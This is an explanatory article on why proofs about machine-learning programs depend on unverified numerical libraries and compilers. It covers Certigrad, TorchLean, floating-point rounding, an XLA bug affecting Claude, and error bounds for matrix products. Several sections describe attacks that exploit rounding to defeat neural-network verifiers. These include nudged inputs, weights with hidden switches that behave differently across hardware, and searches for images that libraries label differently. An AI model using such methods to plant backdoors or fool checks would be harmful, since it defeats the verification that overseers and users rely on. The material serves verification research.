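# Unverified numerical libraries in formally guaranteed machine learning: what verifying BLAS and XLA would require

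## What does a formal guarantee about a machine-learning program cover, and where does the library come in?

Formal verification uses a computer-checkable proof to show that a program does what a precise description requires. Its best-known successes are in ordinary software, such as the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. It is newer in machine learning, where researchers have proved that certain programs compute the right gradients (the derivatives used to train a model) and that certain classifiers give the same answer when an input changes slightly. Nearly all of these programs rely on an unverified linear-algebra library or compiler for their arithmetic, so the guarantee holds only if that code does what the proof assumes.

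### Proofs, specifications and rounding

People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) for writing definitions, programs, theorems and proofs. A small component called the proof checker checks every step of the finished proof, so readers who trust the checker don't need to follow the proof themselves.

No checker can determine whether a theorem is the one people wanted, because that depends on the specification, the formal statement of what a program must compute. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, give an example with softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ), which is common in neural networks. Their specification requires a program g to return the derivative of softplus at every real number x. A programmer who writes g(x) = 1/(1 + eˣ) gets stuck in the proof at the equation 1/(1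 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false. The right-hand side is the correct derivative, and the proof can be completed once g returns it.

Even the corrected program cannot run as the theorem describes it, because a real number can have infinitely many digits, which no computer can store. Lean runs an approximation instead, which returns 0.958576 for x = π. The theorem is about real numbers, but the approximation relies on routines for exponentials and division that are not part of the theorem. Those routines, the proof checker and the processor all belong to the trusted base, which is everything that nobody has proved correct but that must be correct for a proved guarantee to hold of the running system.

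The approximation uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, binary32, keeps 24 binary digits, and after every addition or multiplication the processor normally rounds the result to the nearest number that fits. For an arithmetic operation ∘ on two floating-point numbers a and b, the computed result satisfies

$$\mathrm{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u,$$

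as long as it is neither too large nor too small for the format. The number u, the unit roundoff, is the largest relative error of one rounding. It is 2⁻²⁴ for binary32, about six parts in a hundred million, and 2⁻⁸, about 0.4%, for bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in machine learning.

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In binary32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice gives 16,777,216, because each result is rounded back to that number, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, often a long one, and each library has its own accumulation order, the order in which it adds the terms. Two bug-free libraries can therefore return different results for the same matrices, and such differences can occasionally change a classifier's prediction.

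### What BLAS and XLA do

BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) is the standard interface for vector and matrix routines. Netlib, the software repository that distributes a reference version, sorts the routines into three levels. Level 1 routines operate on vectors, Level 2 on a matrix and a vector, and Level 3 on two matrices. Most of the computing time in a neural network goes to GEMM, the Level 3 routine for general matrix multiplication.

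BLAS is an interface with many implementations. Netlib offers the reference version, written in unoptimised Fortran, for people who can find nothing faster. Processor makers and independent vendors supply versions for particular machines, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS for its graphics processors (GPUs). "Verifying BLAS" can therefore only mean verifying one implementation at a time, and a proof about one gives no assurance about the others.

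XLA is a compiler that takes a whole program of operations on tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions), written in the frameworks JAX or TensorFlow, and produces code for processors, GPUs and Google's TPU chips. It receives the program in StableHLO, a portable language of tensor operations, and converts it to an internal form, HLO. It then replaces expressions with others that are supposed to be equal and merges neighbouring operations. Unlike a BLAS implementation, which decides how to carry out one multiplication, XLA can therefore also change which operations are performed. To carry them out, it either calls a library such as cuBLAS or generates its own GPU kernels, which are programs that many GPU threads run in parallel.

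### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues present their system, Certigrad, as the first use of machine-checkable proofs in developing machine-learning systems. They built it because bugs in such systems are hard to detect. A wrong gradient can make training stall, but so can noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability, and people tend to blame one of those first. Selsam and colleagues give an example from Theano, a library then almost ten years old, in which one user's model kept diverging in the middle of training. The developers ran various experiments before agreeing that an implementation error was the most likely cause, and they had still not found the error when the paper appeared.

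Certigrad works on stochastic computation graphs, in which each node is an operation and some nodes draw random numbers. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the expected value of the total cost over those random draws. Instead of computing the gradient of that expectation exactly, Certigrad draws one set of random values, propagates derivatives backwards through the graph, and returns a noisy gradient. Being correct here means that the noise averages out:

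$$\mathbb{E}_{g,\theta}\left[\mathrm{bprop}(g,\theta,X_{1:n})\right] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{g,\theta}\left[\mathrm{cost}(g,X_{1:n})\right]$$

In this formula, g is the graph, θ its parameters, X₁ to Xₙ the values at its n nodes, bprop the program, and cost the sum over the graph's final nodes. The expected value of the sampled gradient equals the gradient of the expected loss.

The theorem has preconditions, which the researchers found partly by failing to prove it without them. The graph must be well formed, the derivatives and integrals involved must exist, and moving the gradient inside the integral must be valid. The researchers also wrote a program that proves these conditions for particular models, and ran it on the variational autoencoder that they later trained. They first proved a simple, slow version of backpropagation correct, then proved that a faster version, which stores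 intermediate results, is equivalent to it. The faster code was short, but the second proof still revealed two mistakes in it.

The trusted base also includes some of the mathematics. Selsam and colleagues assumed the familiar properties of the real numbers and the integral as axioms rather than constructing either one. Axioms must be chosen carefully, because a single false one is enough to prove anything. For example, one can derive 0 = 1 from the rule x/x = 1 if it lacks the condition that x is not zero. In their first draft, Selsam and colleagues knowingly used unsound axioms that omitted integrability conditions. Correcting these later added preconditions to the theorem but did not change the program.

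To run Certigrad, its developers made two substitutions. First, they replaced every real number with a floating-point number. They concede that this "technically invalidates the specification", but they regard rounding errors as well understood and possible to rule out by further proof. Second, they replaced the tensor operations with Eigen, an optimised C++ library for linear algebra, which they connected to Lean through a thin layer of C++. According to a footnote, the theorem's validity then "becomes contingent on Eigen's matrix operations", which have to compute the same functions as the operations in the proof.

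Taken literally, that condition cannot hold. The operations in the proof act on real numbers and Eigen's act on floating-point numbers, so on most inputs their results differ in the last digits. The footnote must mean something weaker, perhaps that Eigen would be right if one ignored rounding, or that its results are close enough. Neither reading is stated formally in Certigrad, so nobody could yet have proved Eigen correct in the sense the theorem needs. The paper adds that "developers could achieve even higher assurance by verifying their optimized tensor code as well", but does not pursue this.

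Selsam and colleagues trained the same autoencoder in Certigrad and TensorFlow, using the MNIST images of handwritten digits and two processor cores. The loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took only 7% longer per epoch (one pass through the training data). Certigrad is nearly as fast because the proof adds no running time and Eigen does the matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the training time. The part of the program that the proof covers therefore does little of the heavy computing.

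The matching loss curves are some evidence that Eigen worked correctly, but they come from one model on one data set, and the paper opens by arguing that such empirical evidence lets implementation errors survive for years. The theorem is still useful because it rules out mistakes in deriving and coding gradients, which are easy to make and hard to notice. By contrast, a popular library's many users would probably notice a grossly wrong product, though they could more easily miss an error confined to unusual matrix sizes or extreme values.

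### TorchLean and its declared boundaries

Nine years later the boundary is in the same place, but its description has moved from a footnote into the code. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, describe a framework in Lean 4 where users define and train networks much as they would in PyTorch, the most familiar framework of this kind. TorchLean turns a supported network into a graph G whose nodes carry operator tags such as "matmul" or "softmax", and gives the graph an exact mathematical meaning, written ⟦G⟧. The central theorem is about gradients again:

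$$\mathrm{backprop}(G,x,\bar y) = \left(D⟦G⟧(x)\right)^{*}\,\bar y$$

D⟦G⟧(x) is the derivative of the network's function at the input x, the star marks its adjoint (for matrices, the transpose), and ȳ contains a weight for each output. If the network outputs a single loss value and ȳ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary gradient. The formula holds over the real numbers for every well-typed graph whose operators all have correct derivative rules.

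The same graph can also be evaluated with other kinds of arithmetic, and for each kind George and colleagues record what has and has not been proved in Lean.

| Arithmetic | Purpose in TorchLean | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | Theorems about gradients | Lean proofs |
| Real numbers with a rounding after each step | Bounds on rounding error | Lean proofs |
| IEEE32Exec, a bit-level model of binary32 in Lean | Running a network with fully defined rounding | Lean proofs for core operations on finite values; its match with hardware is an assumption |
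| Lean's built-in Float32 | Fast execution | An assumption: the proof checker cannot see inside it |
| GPU code and vendor libraries | Larger training runs | Declared agreement contracts, supported by tests |

One experiment in the paper suggests why people do not use only the options in the rows with proofs. One stage of a search for counterexamples to a neural controller's safety took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. Part of that gap comes from comparing research code with a mature framework rather than from the arithmetic, but nobody trains a sizeable network at the slower speed.

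For speed, TorchLean therefore calls GPU routines through a foreign-function interface, which lets a program in one language run compiled code from another. Lean declares each routine by name and type. The routine for batched matrix multiplication takes two buffers of numbers and their dimensions, and returns a buffer. A wrapper can check shapes and number formats before the call, but the computation runs in C and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, and in this case ends in a cuBLAS call. Nothing in Lean's logic specifies how the returned numbers relate to the inputs. George and colleagues treat these routines as runtime interfaces, "not as silently verified code". Even the buffer type needs one axiom, that such an object exists, which TorchLean's *Trusted CUDA Runtime Boundary* explicitly includes in the trusted base.

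What connects the two sides is a contract for each operator τ:

$$\mathrm{native}_\tau(x) \approx ⟦\tau⟧_{\mathrm{Float32}}(x)$$

The sign ≈ can mean identical bits or agreement within a stated tolerance. The contract lists the conditions for that agreement, including memory layout, rounding mode and the order of additions. If the agreement is supported by tests rather than a proof, TorchLean records it as an assumption.

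TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*, a guide to an earlier version of the GPU code, shows how such an assumption would enter a proof. If the GPU's additions, multiplications, divisions, square roots and fused multiply-adds (a product and a sum with a single rounding) return the same bits as IEEE32Exec, then the error bounds proved in Lean for IEEE32Exec also hold for those GPU operations. To transfer a proof about the exact bits of a matrix product, one must also assume that cuBLAS adds in the order the specification prescribes and uses fused operations in the same places. The developers test the GPU code against CPU versions and small reference cases, but they describe passing these tests as engineering evidence, not a theorem.

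According to the project's later documentation, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean's GPU path now runs on LibTorch, the C++ library underneath PyTorch, which the developers again place outside the Lean proofs. Those proofs cover the derivative rules in TorchLean's table of operators, over the real numbers, and TorchLean executes those rules on a CPU. On a GPU, LibTorch computes the local derivatives and Lean code only combines them, so the proved rules are not the ones that run. The developers have meanwhile added tools that prove rounding-error bounds for operators defined in Lean, which narrows the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic, but LibTorch remains outside the proofs.

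Unverified arithmetic can also appear inside the checking. On 30 benchmark questions about whether small MNIST classifiers are robust, TorchLean's own methods confirmed up to 6 by computing bounds on the network's outputs. George and colleagues count these as verified in Lean, but the Lean program computes the bounds in built-in floating point, which the proof checker cannot inspect. The later documentation is more careful, stating that a checker's acceptance of a result is a guarantee only if the checker has been proved sound, and only under the assumptions of that proof.

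TorchLean improves on Certigrad by naming and stating each assumption in Lean, so that a theorem can list it as a hypothesis and somebody can later try to prove it. Its trusted base is not obviously smaller than Certigrad's.

### A system without the boundary

A proof about derivatives need not involve a numerical library at all. Shahin (2026), in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, takes a function of one variable as a formula and returns a formula for its derivative, a condition under which it is valid, and a proof that Lean's checker accepts. For log(3/x) the condition is that neither x nor 3/x is zero. Shahin ran the method on 500 randomly generated functions. It succeeded on all of them, with a median time of 0.18 seconds, and the proofs use only Lean's standard axioms, where Certigrad had assumed its calculus. (One of the 500 results is empty: its condition requires a product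 with a zero factor to be non-zero, so the proof is valid and applies nowhere.)

The program uses no numerical library because it evaluates nothing numerically. Its input and output are expressions over the real numbers, and the theorem covers the program's entire output. Computing the derivative's value at a point requires numerical evaluation, which the theorem does not cover, and Shahin leaves proofs about floating-point evaluation to future work. The approach is also still far from handling a neural network, whose loss depends on very many variables.

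### The layers between theorem and result

In a system that computes numbers, the theorem usually concerns the top layer of a stack, while the bottom layer produces the result. A fault in any layer can make the result differ from what the theorem guarantees.

1. The model is the network as a mathematical function or a graph of tensor operations. The gradient theorems of Certigrad and TorchLean are about this layer. If the model began as Python code, the graph may already differ from it: TorchLean checks the structure and types of an imported graph, but does not prove that it matches the Python program.

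2. The graph compiler, such as XLA, rewrites the graph and turns it into library calls and generated GPU kernels. Certigrad does without one and calls Eigen for its tensor operations, while the project *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* generates StableHLO from Lean and passes it to IREE, another compiler of this kind.

3. The library or GPU kernel does the arithmetic and fixes the accumulation order. Eigen, cuBLAS and LibTorch sit here, together with the wrappers that carry data in and out. TorchLean's earlier GPU code stored matrices row by row while cuBLAS expects them column by column, so a mistake in the wrapper could have produced the wrong product without any error message.

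4. The assembler, with the compiler before it, translates the library's source code into machine instructions. For NVIDIA GPUs the last documented stage is PTX, an assembly-like language, and a closed tool turns PTX into the code that runs.

5. The hardware executes those instructions, under the control of a driver. On recent GPUs much of the matrix work goes to tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tiles of a matrix in low precision, and the guide to TorchLean's earlier GPU code lists them among the things for which TorchLean has no proof.

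## How can an unverified library make a proved guarantee false?

Suppose a theorem is proved about a function f, but the machine computes a function g. The proof applies to g only if g equals f or is so close to f that the difference cannot matter. Certigrad and TorchLean assume some version of this condition for Eigen, cuBLAS and LibTorch. If the assumption is wrong, the proof about f is still valid, so checking the proof does not reveal the error.

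### The condition behind the guarantee

Take a robustness theorem about a classifier. Let f(x) be the margin on input x, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the classifier is right whenever f(x) is positive. A verifier, which is a program that tries to prove such properties, shows that f is positive on a region D, for example on all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. The user wants g to be positive on D, and that takes two facts:

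$$\big(\forall x\in D:\ f(x)>\delta\big)\ \text{ and }\ \big(\forall x\in D:\ |g(x)-f(x)|\le\delta\big)\ \Longrightarrow\ \forall x\in D:\ g(x)>0$$

Here δ is the largest error that the arithmetic may introduce. If δ is zero, g equals f and the original theorem is enough. If δ is positive, however small, it is not enough to prove that f is positive; the proof must also show that the margin exceeds δ. Gradient theorems tolerate errors better. If Eigen's errors change Certigrad's sampled gradient by at most δ, its average is also off by at most δ, which is a weaker guarantee than the original but still useful.

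When f is a function on the real numbers, δ cannot be zero even for a library without bugs, because of rounding.

g is also not a single function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the deployed network as r(x; θ, ℰ), where θ stands for the weights and ℰ for the whole environment: number format, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order varies from run to run, r(x; θ, ℰ) is a set of possible outputs, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. Rounding also affects the property itself. A slightly negative exact margin can round to zero, so a test that accepts margins of zero or more may pass on the machine even though it would fail in exact arithmetic.

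### A label that depends on the order of addition

Suppose a classifier has the weights 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ and outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 1. When all four inputs are 1, the sum in exact real arithmetic is 2, so the output is "yes".

A library that adds from left to right in binary32 loses both 1s to rounding, as in the earlier example, leaving 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. The last weight brings the sum to 0, so the answer is no. A second library adds the two 1s first, so its running sum is 2, then 16,777,218, then 2 again, and its answer is yes.

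Both libraries round every operation correctly. Before the final subtraction, their results differ by about one part in eight million, which most test suites would accept. The subtraction cancels the large terms but leaves the whole difference, so the left-to-right answer is wrong by 100%. The exact sum is close to the threshold only relative to the numbers being added, not relative to its own size. Error bounds for matrix products also depend on the numbers being added.

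### Kinds of failure

Accumulation order is only one of several ways in which g can depart from f, and they do not all break the same assumption.

| Kind of failure | Example | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bug | A routine returns a wrong matrix for unusual dimensions | Equality and any useful error bound |
| Memory error | A GPU kernel writes past the end of its output | Also the assumption that the call changes nothing else |
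| Accumulation order | Two libraries add the same products in different orders | Equality, though an error bound can still hold |
| Reduced or excess precision | The hardware rounds inputs to fewer digits, or the compiler keeps more digits than the program asked for | Equality; with fewer digits, also a bound derived for the wider format |
| Special values | A partial sum overflows to infinity in one order but not in another | Equality and any bound that assumes finite numbers |
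| Algorithm choice at run time | The library switches routines when the batch size changes | The assumption that g is one fixed function |

Only the plain bug and the memory error are certainly defects. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch et al., 2025) points out that the BLAS specification defines the inputs and outputs of each operation but not the order of the steps. The specification accepts any algorithm whose results are "close enough to the usual algorithms" in textbooks. Library developers can therefore cut matrices into blocks that suit each processor's cache, and each choice of blocks groups the terms of the sum differently. A proof can't use "close enough" as a bound because it gives no value for δ.

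Infinity and NaN ("not a number") are rare, but they can prevent a monitor from raising an alarm. The largest finite binary32 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a program adds 3 × 10³⁸ to itself and then subtracts 3 × 10³⁸, the result is infinity, but subtracting first gives the right answer. Infinity minus infinity gives NaN, and an ordinary comparison such as "less than" with NaN is always false. A monitor that raises an alarm when the margin is less than zero would therefore not raise one when the margin is NaN.

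Deep-learning libraries routinely choose among algorithms at run time. NVIDIA's cuDNN, for example, offers several algorithms for convolution, the sliding weighted sum central to image classifiers. One of them, Winograd's, needs fewer multiplications and runs faster, but has larger rounding errors. An error bound for one algorithm doesn't necessarily cover another in the same library.

### A compiler fault that reached users

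In August 2025, an outright bug in XLA affected people using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes. Claude produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible token, then draws one at random from the more probable ones to avoid nonsense. On Google's TPUs, Anthropic's code found these more probable tokens with approximate top-k, a fast operation that may miss some low-ranking candidates but should not miss the most probable one.

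A latent bug in XLA's TPU compiler sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results and drop the most probable token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The code that reproduced the bug on TPUs gave correct results on CPUs.

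Anthropic confirmed that the problem affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, although its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. They rolled back the change on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and on Opus 3 on 12 September, and switched to exact top-k. Their evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

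Nobody had proved anything about this code, so no theorem failed. If someone had proved that the sampling program always keeps the most probable token, the theorem would have held for the program as written but not for the one XLA produced, and no reasonable δ would have covered the difference.

The same investigation also found a case of excess precision. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared when the sampling temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. Claude computes token probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in binary32, and XLA by default may keep the extra digits. As a result, different operations identified different tokens as the most probable.

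A made-up example shows how extra accuracy can do harm. One step computes the highest probability as 0.2504 in binary32. Another step stores the same probability in bfloat16, where it rounds to 0.25, and keeps only tokens whose probability is at least the maximum. Because 0.25 is less than 0.2504, this step discards the most probable token. Each number is correct for its format, and Anthropic describes the conversion as expected behaviour of a compiler setting, not a bug. In August the engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the top-k fault that the workaround had been masking.

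### Attacks on verified networks

A library without any such fault can still make a certificate false. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) demonstrated this for MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which is supposed to either prove a property or return a counterexample. MIPVerify looks for the allowed image with the smallest margin and declares the network robust if that margin is positive. It treats the network as a function on the real numbers, although its solver computes in double precision (binary64).

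Jia and Rinard trained small image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR10, on a scale from 0 to 1. To attack a classifier, they took an image that MIPVerify had certified and dimmed it until the certificate only just held, so that lowering the brightness factor by another ten-millionth or less would lose it. They then used the verifier to find the allowed variation of the dimmed image with almost no margin left, and randomly changed its pixels by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a time until the deployed network misclassified it.

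They tried 32 images from each data set on five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. Of the 320 cases, 82 produced an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. Every implementation failed at least eight times, and the one based on Winograd's algorithm failed in 32 of its 64 cases. In 18 of the 82 failures, no nudging was needed because the deployed network's result for the image already differed from the verifier's.

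The experiment does not isolate the library's effect, because MIPVerify's solver also makes rounding errors, and some of the 82 certificates may have been false of the real-valued network as well. The starting images were also artificial, since few photographs are within a ten-millionth of losing their certificate. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) removed this second limitation in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* by finding violations inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

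Verifiers that overestimate the possible range of a network's output are harder to exploit. CROWN, one of these, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so the attack had no certificate to break. Jia and Rinard then designed the network too. CROWN merges consecutive layers by multiplying their weights together, which the deployed network does not do. In the network they built, one output is always 10⁻⁷ and the other is zero over the real numbers, but they found inputs for which rounding pushed the second output above the first in all five implementations. They warn against the obvious fix of proving robustness for 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Nobody had proved that the verifier's error was smaller than the difference, and scaling a network's scores can make the error larger than that.

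A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors with interval arithmetic. It represents each number by a lower bound, which it rounds down, and an upper bound, which it rounds up, so the exact result always lies between them. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier theoretically sound, but show that it is not necessarily practically sound, meaning correct about the deployed network.

In the four-term sum above, for example, a verifier that adds the two 1s first makes no rounding error and obtains the interval from 2 to 2. The exact value is 2, but a library that adds from left to right returns 0, which lies outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the verifier follows the deployed order and precision. They also prove that if a machine may use any order, some order will make the verifier's interval miss a possible result. The proof therefore depends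 on knowing the order, which may not be public for a closed library.

To test existing verifiers, they hid switches in an MNIST classifier. One switch computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in binary32 and 1 in binary64. Others use longer sums of this type to detect the order of addition. The network was designed to change its predictions when a switch is in the wrong state. The modified networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. One of them, running in PyTorch on a GPU, had an accuracy of 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten, with the same weights, images and library in both runs.

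Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images:

| Hidden switch | Seen to change predictions in deployment? | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | Yes, in several environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | Yes, in one environment | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | No, in none of eight environments | 10 of 10 |

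The failures on the hardest switch are the weakest evidence against the verifiers, because no environment that Szász and colleagues tried triggered that switch. They argue, however, that nobody can list all the orders a complicated system might use, so a sound verifier should allow for every one. The number-format switch provides stronger evidence because it works on ordinary hardware, and every verifier configuration certified images on which the deployed network fails.

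These attacks require control over the weights. Someone who trains a network usually has no reason to expect weights like 2²⁴ that cancel out, but someone who downloads a model and runs a verifier before trusting it faces this risk. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) studies models whose predictions depend on the GPU that runs them.

### Libraries that disagree about an image

An attacker who cannot alter the network can still look for inputs on which two libraries give different results. Möller and colleagues searched for such inputs across six linear-algebra libraries: OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL, Apple Accelerate and NVIDIA's cuBLAS. They required every input they found to be a valid 8-bit image, which rules out the ten-millionth pixel adjustments that Jia and Rinard used.

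Möller and colleagues run the same network on two libraries and search for an image that the two label differently. They give each library a different target label, find the direction that would move the image toward each target, and repeatedly move the image in the average of the two directions. This leaves the image very near the decision boundary, where the label changes, and the search stops when the two libraries produce different labels. They tried this on 1,024 test images for each pair of libraries (128 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs).

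| Data set | OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen and MKL, in pairs | cuBLAS with any other library |
|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR10 | 9–16% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet | 27–35% | 100% |

The middle column is the cleaner comparison, because those four libraries ran on the same Intel processor, one image at a time, with the same PyTorch code. cuBLAS ran on a different machine with a GPU, so both the hardware and the library changed. Möller and colleagues attribute most of the gap to convolution. The GPU has its own convolution implementation, whereas PyTorch appears to use a single one for all the processor libraries, so only the network's final layers differed between them.

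When Möller and colleagues slightly changed the pixel values of the conflicting images, many of the resulting images also produced conflicts. For processor libraries, these regions of conflicting images rarely extended more than 100 floating-point steps (the distance from one representable number to the next), but for cuBLAS on CIFAR10 they extended up to 100,000 steps.

When two libraries give an image different labels, at least one of them disagrees with the real-valued network. The experiment by Möller and colleagues refutes the assumption that all BLAS libraries give an image the same label. A certificate that reaches right up to the decision boundary, as those from a complete verifier can, depends on that assumption. The experiment doesn't by itself refute a robustness certificate, because it used ordinary networks without certificates and images on the decision boundary, where no robustness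 certificate would hold.

### Ordinary inputs

A practitioner might reply, with good evidence, that these label changes require an attacker and almost never occur on ordinary inputs. Möller and colleagues also tested standard adversarial examples, which are designed to mislead a classifier but not to make two libraries produce different labels, and found no conflicts between processor libraries.

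The largest relevant measurement comes from Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. They trained 180 text classifiers, kept the 158 that were clearly better than guessing, and varied how the models were run, one detail at a time. Repeated runs with identical settings gave bit-for-bit identical scores, so any difference came from the detail they had changed. In binary32, changing the batch size altered none of the labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 10⁻⁵. If the comparisons were independent, the rate of changed labels would be below about one in 75,000 with 95% confidence. The true limit is somewhat looser because the same texts and models recur across comparisons.

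Kasa and colleagues also explain why such changes are rare. If no score moves by more than ε, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2ε, so a label can change only if the top two scores were already within 2ε of each other. Most of their test texts had much wider gaps.

But the reassuring figure depends on binary32. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved one prediction's probability by as much as 56.7 percentage points. Switching from binary32 to bfloat16 changed no labels for classifiers based on BERT, a model that reads a whole text and outputs a class, but changed about 1% of labels for GPT-2 classifiers that compare how probable the text is under each class. With 8-bit integers, the other texts in a batch could also affect a prediction, because one version computed a common scale factor from the whole batch. At a batch size of 256, this changed about 3.7% of the GPT-2 classifiers'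 labels.

Padding, not rounding, was the most frequent cause of changed labels in the study. A program pads short texts so that it can process texts of different lengths together. In two families of GPT-2 classifiers, the padding shifted the position numbers of the real words, so the model received a different input and about one label in five changed. A perfect library would not have prevented these changes. George and colleagues warn of this kind of mismatch, noting that a certificate for the wrong padding convention is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation.

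Rare disagreements between f and g barely affect guarantees about averages. If f and g give different labels on a fraction p of all inputs, their accuracies differ by at most p, so a disagreement rate of one in 75,000 would not visibly change a claimed accuracy of 98%. Much the same is true of training, because Certigrad's gradients are noisy by design, and rounding errors far smaller than the noise are unlikely to affect the outcome unless they all push in the same direction. But these are statistical arguments about typical inputs, and they need measurements on the actual library and number format. They also don't cover bugs, which have affected Claude's users on ordinary prompts.

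Numerical differences that rarely change the label can still matter when a system acts on the scores instead. A content filter that blocks messages above a fixed probability can change its decision while the most probable class stays the same. These differences also matter when someone must reproduce a result exactly, for example to audit it on a second machine. Kasa and colleagues found that moving a text to a different row of the same batch could change its scores by about 10⁻⁵ on a GPU. This leaves the label unchanged, but the scores no longer match bit for bit.

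A robustness certificate covers every input in a region, and an attacker can choose the worst one, so it doesn't matter how rare failures are. Möller and colleagues propose a defence that adds a tiny amount of noise to each image, computed from the image and a secret key, so that an attacker without the key can't precisely target conflicting inputs. It reduced their attack's success rate on CIFAR10 from about 95% to zero for pairs that include the GPU, and to 0.69% for pairs of processor libraries. This protection is useful, but the conflicting inputs still exist, and a single one inside the certified region makes the theorem false for the network that runs.

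## What should a correct matrix multiplication be required to do?

The BLAS standard doesn't fix the rounded result of a matrix product, so a classifier can label the same image differently with two libraries that are both correct. Verifying a library therefore requires choosing a specification first. The main candidates are equivalence over the reals, an error bound and bit-exact equivalence. They differ in what a user can conclude from the proof and in how freely developers can optimise.

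### Three specifications

Equivalence over the reals is the easiest requirement to state. A routine satisfies it if it would return exactly AB on a machine that never rounded. A proof of this rules out wrong indices, missing terms and transposed matrices. Developers can still write the routine almost any way they like, for example by adding in any order, cutting the matrices into blocks or keeping the sums in a low-precision format, because rounding doesn't count. For the same reason, we can't conclude anything from the proof about the numbers the routine returns. A routine that adds 2⁶⁰ to every entry of the product and then subtracts it again is correct over the reals, but in binary32 it returns 0 for every entry of ordinary size.

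An error bound limits how far each computed entry can be from the exact one. A robustness certificate needs this bound to get a value for δ, but it also needs an analysis of how errors grow from layer to layer, because a network multiplies many matrices in a row. Developers can still reorder the additions as long as every result stays within the bound. They can't use algorithms whose errors exceed it, or keep the sums in a format with too few digits to meet it.

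Bit-exact equivalence requires the library to return the same bits as a reference program on every input. Researchers can then prove theorems about the reference program, rounding included, and apply them to the library with δ = 0. An auditor can also reproduce a score exactly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes another use. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates text while another computes how probable that text was, and if they compute different probabilities for the same token, training optimises something other than the intended objective. However, bit-exactness prevents developers from changing the order of addition, the precision of partial sums or where rounding happens. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the library reproduces any faults in the reference.

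### The error bound, derived from one rounding

One entry of a matrix product is a sum c = a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ. The processor rounds after each of the n multiplications and each of the n − 1 additions, and every rounding multiplies the result by some factor 1 + δ with |δ| ≤ u. The term aᵢbᵢ goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so it picks up at most n such factors. If 1 + θᵢ is their product, the computed entry is

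$$\hat c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i (1+\theta_i)$$

Each factor lies between 1 − u and 1 + u, so |θᵢ| is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. Two elementary facts simplify this: 1 + u ≤ 1/(1 − u), and (1 − u)ⁿ ≥ 1 − nu. Together they give, provided that nu is less than 1,

$$|\theta_i| \le (1+u)^n - 1 \le \frac{1}{1-nu} - 1 = \frac{nu}{1-nu} = \gamma_n$$

The error in c is therefore at most γₙ times the sum of the |aᵢ||bᵢ|. For the whole matrix this becomes

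$$|\hat C - AB| \le \gamma_n\, |A|\,|B|$$

where |A| is A with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and the inequality holds entry by entry. The textbook *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) derives the bound for sums taken from left to right, but no term goes through more than n − 1 additions in any order, so a single proof covers every way of blocking the matrices. Researchers have since carried out proofs of this kind in a proof assistant, for actual programs.

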